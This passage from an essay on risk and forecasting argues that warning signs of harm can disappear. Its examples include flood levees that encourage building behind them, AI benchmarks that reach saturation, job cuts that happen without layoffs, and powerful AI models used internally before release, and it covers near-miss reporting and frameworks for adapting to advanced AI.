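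In the hypothetical example below, the levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 10% to 0.5%, and the town then grows sixfold.

| | No levee | Levee, same town | Levee, town six times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in one flood | £10 million | £10 million | £60 million |
| Average loss per year | £1 million | £50,000 | £300,000 |
| Chance of 30 years without a flood | 4% | 86% | 86% |

The levee still reduces the average loss unless the town grows more than twentyfold. But the worst loss has risen sixfold, and the town will probably go a generation without a flood while this happens. Anyone who judges the danger by counting floods will therefore think it has almost gone.

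One example is the village of Char Jabbar in Bangladesh. According to *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality*, engineers built new levees there in 1964 and many people moved in behind them. In November 1970, a cyclone drove water over the levees and about 6,000 people died.

The evidence from richer countries is more mixed. *An interdisciplinary research agenda to explore the unintended consequences* (Di Baldassarre, Kreibich and colleagues, 2018) reviews a Dutch study in which the urban area at risk of flooding grew sixfold during the twentieth century. The share of Dutch urban land in flood-prone areas fell after a catastrophic flood in 1953, then rose from about 27% to 31% as new defences were built. In north-eastern Italy, residents strongly agreed that protection works make people feel safe (4.49 on a scale of 1 to 5). They also tended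 to agree, wrongly, that the works rule out serious damage (3.92). But studies in Germany and France found that households in protected areas sometimes took more precautions than other households. The insurance system partly explains the German result.

Growth behind a levee may also be deliberate, since governments often build levees so that people can use valuable land. Ding, Lin and colleagues found in *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* that urban growth on American floodplains sped up by 62% after levee construction, compared with 29% in the surrounding counties. The levees may not have caused this difference, because engineers may have built them where towns were about to expand. The effect weakened and then reversed from the late 1970s, which Ding and colleagues attribute to laws restricting building on floodplains.

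Safety lines on maps may have a similar effect. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* reports that 24% of all developed land lies within 250 metres of the edge of the official floodplain. Flooding may extend beyond that edge, where the floodplain rules no longer apply.

Di Baldassarre and colleagues recommend monitoring exposure and preparedness over decades, as well as the floods themselves. The same applies to software. Suppose a firm cuts an AI tool's error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, then uses it for fifty times as many decisions. The number of errors halves, but a firm that counted only errors would miss that a fault affecting all the decisions at once would now do far more damage.

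### Tests that models outgrow

Evidence can also disappear because a test reaches the limit of what it can measure. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and Tier 4 contains the hardest. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer be used to tell the best models apart.

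The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 of the original 50 in Tier 4. Some early models may have lost marks for correct answers, but this can't explain most of the rise. If 42% of Tier 4 was faulty and the best model of July 2025 had solved every faulty problem, its true score would have been only 47%.

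If the score followed a logistic curve over those 14 months, it took about nine months to go from 10% to 90%. A replacement test may take five months to build, as AISI's hardest simulated network did. To have it ready when models reach 90%, its builders would have to start when models score about 46%, while the old test still seems to be working well. Near the top of the curve, at 97.6%, a small gain in ability raises the score by less than a tenth as much as the same gain would at 50%.

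METR has a similar problem with long tasks. It warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so a model with a 20-hour time horizon might look much like one with a 60-hour horizon. A chart that flattens around 16 hours reflects the limit of the tasks and isn't evidence that progress has slowed.

Testers can reduce the problem by running old and new tests side by side for a while to link the two scales. They can also report a result near a test's limit as a minimum, as METR did for Claude Mythos Preview. For some purposes, they could keep the same tasks and require greater reliability, since a model that succeeds half the time is still far from succeeding 99 times in 100.

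### Job cuts without layoffs

An employer that needs fewer people can often wait for some to leave. Suppose 20% of a firm's staff resign or retire each year. If the firm needs 10% fewer people each year, it can fill half the vacancies and dismiss nobody. If it needs 30% fewer, it must stop hiring and dismiss another 10% of its staff.

layoffs = needed reduction − voluntary departures (or zero, if departures are larger)

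Layoffs therefore measure how far the pace of cuts exceeds normal turnover. They can stay at zero through years of steady decline in employment, then jump when the decline speeds up slightly. In the 1920s, when as many as 40% of telephone operators left each year, a company could have halved their number in 16 months without dismissing anyone.

Layoffs can also rise when technology has not changed, because people resign less often when jobs are hard to find. If voluntary departures in the example drop from 20% to 5%, a firm that needs 10% fewer staff has to lay off 5% of its workforce.

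The payroll records of young American workers in AI-exposed occupations fit this pattern. A better warning system would count new hires by age and occupation. The US government's monthly survey of job openings and turnover counts hires but doesn't break them down by either. Payroll companies already have much of this information.

Hiring figures alone would still not show what happens to the people who weren't hired. Researchers could track what work each year's graduates find and compare it with the work earlier classes found. This would show whether the graduates were worse off, but not whether AI was the cause.

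### Powerful models in use before release

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent much of the next seven months testing it and making it safer before releasing it in March 2023. The delay was a sensible precaution, but it meant most outsiders had to judge the state of AI by weaker models until then.

The same delay hides more when progress is faster. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a company whose best internal model is seven months ahead of its public one can already automate tasks 3.4 times as long as the public model can. Outsiders who extrapolate from released models will expect each new ability seven months too late.

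An internal model can affect people outside the company before its release, as happened to Hugging Face in July. Keeping a model internal lengthens the adaptation buffer only for people who know what the model can do. A hospital that first hears of a new hacking ability on release day gets no extra time to prepare from the months of testing.

Companies could fix part of this by reporting test results when they start using a model internally instead of when they sell it. California's SB 53 partly does this by requiring large developers to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. State officials may therefore get an earlier signal, but the public does not, and the companies do the assessments themselves. Some secrecy is reasonable because publishing details of a dangerous ability could help attackers. But developers can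 usually disclose how capable a model is without explaining how to misuse it, whereas the wartime physicists had to keep even their project's existence secret.

### Adaptation that produces warning

People who prepare for a harm often learn more about it. *Debates—Perspectives on socio-hydrology* (Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues, 2015) describes communities that set up early warning systems and change their land-use plans after a flood. Where floods are frequent, vulnerability often falls. Small harms that people survive and record can therefore give earlier warning of a large one.

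Recording near misses is useful only if the records reach people who can act on them. In December 1974 a TWA crew descended too early because of an ambiguous instruction and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. In 1976 American authorities set up a confidential system that let pilots from any airline report near misses to NASA, which does not regulate or punish pilots.

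A reporting system of this kind could be useful for AI in the same way, but its figures would need careful interpretation, because people file more reports when they trust the system more, even if accidents become rarer. NASA's reports are therefore more useful for identifying a new type of danger than for measuring how common it is.

Staged release is another way to learn early. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest, and looked for misuse between releases. It reported no strong evidence of misuse before it released the largest. This was only mildly reassuring, because criminals may have had little use for the smaller versions, and nine months is a short time for a harm to appear and for someone to trace it. A stage provides a useful warning only if it lasts long enough for both to happen.

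The third method is to attack one's own defences. In mid-1997 Chrysler shut down its assembly plant in Sterling Heights and set the clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system then stopped anyone from entering or leaving, and the time clocks failed, so the company could not have paid its workers. Chrysler learned this about 30 months early, without waiting for a real accident. The test worked so well because everyone knew the date and the cause of the trouble, whereas a bank testing itself against future AI attacks has to guess at both.

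### Avoid, defend and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues set out a general plan for adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). Like Toner, they expect that controlling who has powerful AI systems will get harder, so they also want society to reduce the harm from abilities that have already spread. They group the ways of doing this by the point at which each one interrupts the harm.

One example is a terrorist cyberattack on essential infrastructure, such as a power grid. A government can avoid the harmful use of AI by deterring attackers or making it harder for them to use it this way. Grid operators can defend against an attack by finding and repairing weaknesses so that it fails. They can also remedy the damage by keeping backup equipment and practising how to restore power, so that a successful attack causes a shorter blackout.

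Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeated cycle in which people identify and assess a risk, choose a response and carry it out. The time these steps take is the response time in the warning-time inequality. The cycle works if society finishes it before the ability that creates the risk spreads widely, or at least before serious harm follows. Suppose one round takes 18 months. If open models match a closed model's hacking ability after four to seven months, the response will arrive 11 to 14 months after the ability becomes widely available, and by then newer models will have raised new risks. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on development and access, which could provide some of the missing time.

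Adaptation depends on evidence of a threat, but successful adaptation may remove that evidence. If grid operators stop nearly every attack, officials may see few incidents and cut the budget for protecting the grid. Operators can guard against this by counting attempted attacks and hiring people to test the grid's defences.

Remedies require the least forecasting, if the damage can be repaired. A hospital that can restore its records within a day does not need to know which AI model an attacker will use, so it can prepare before any specific signal appears. It still has to rehearse the restoration, because otherwise it may not discover a faulty backup until it needs it.
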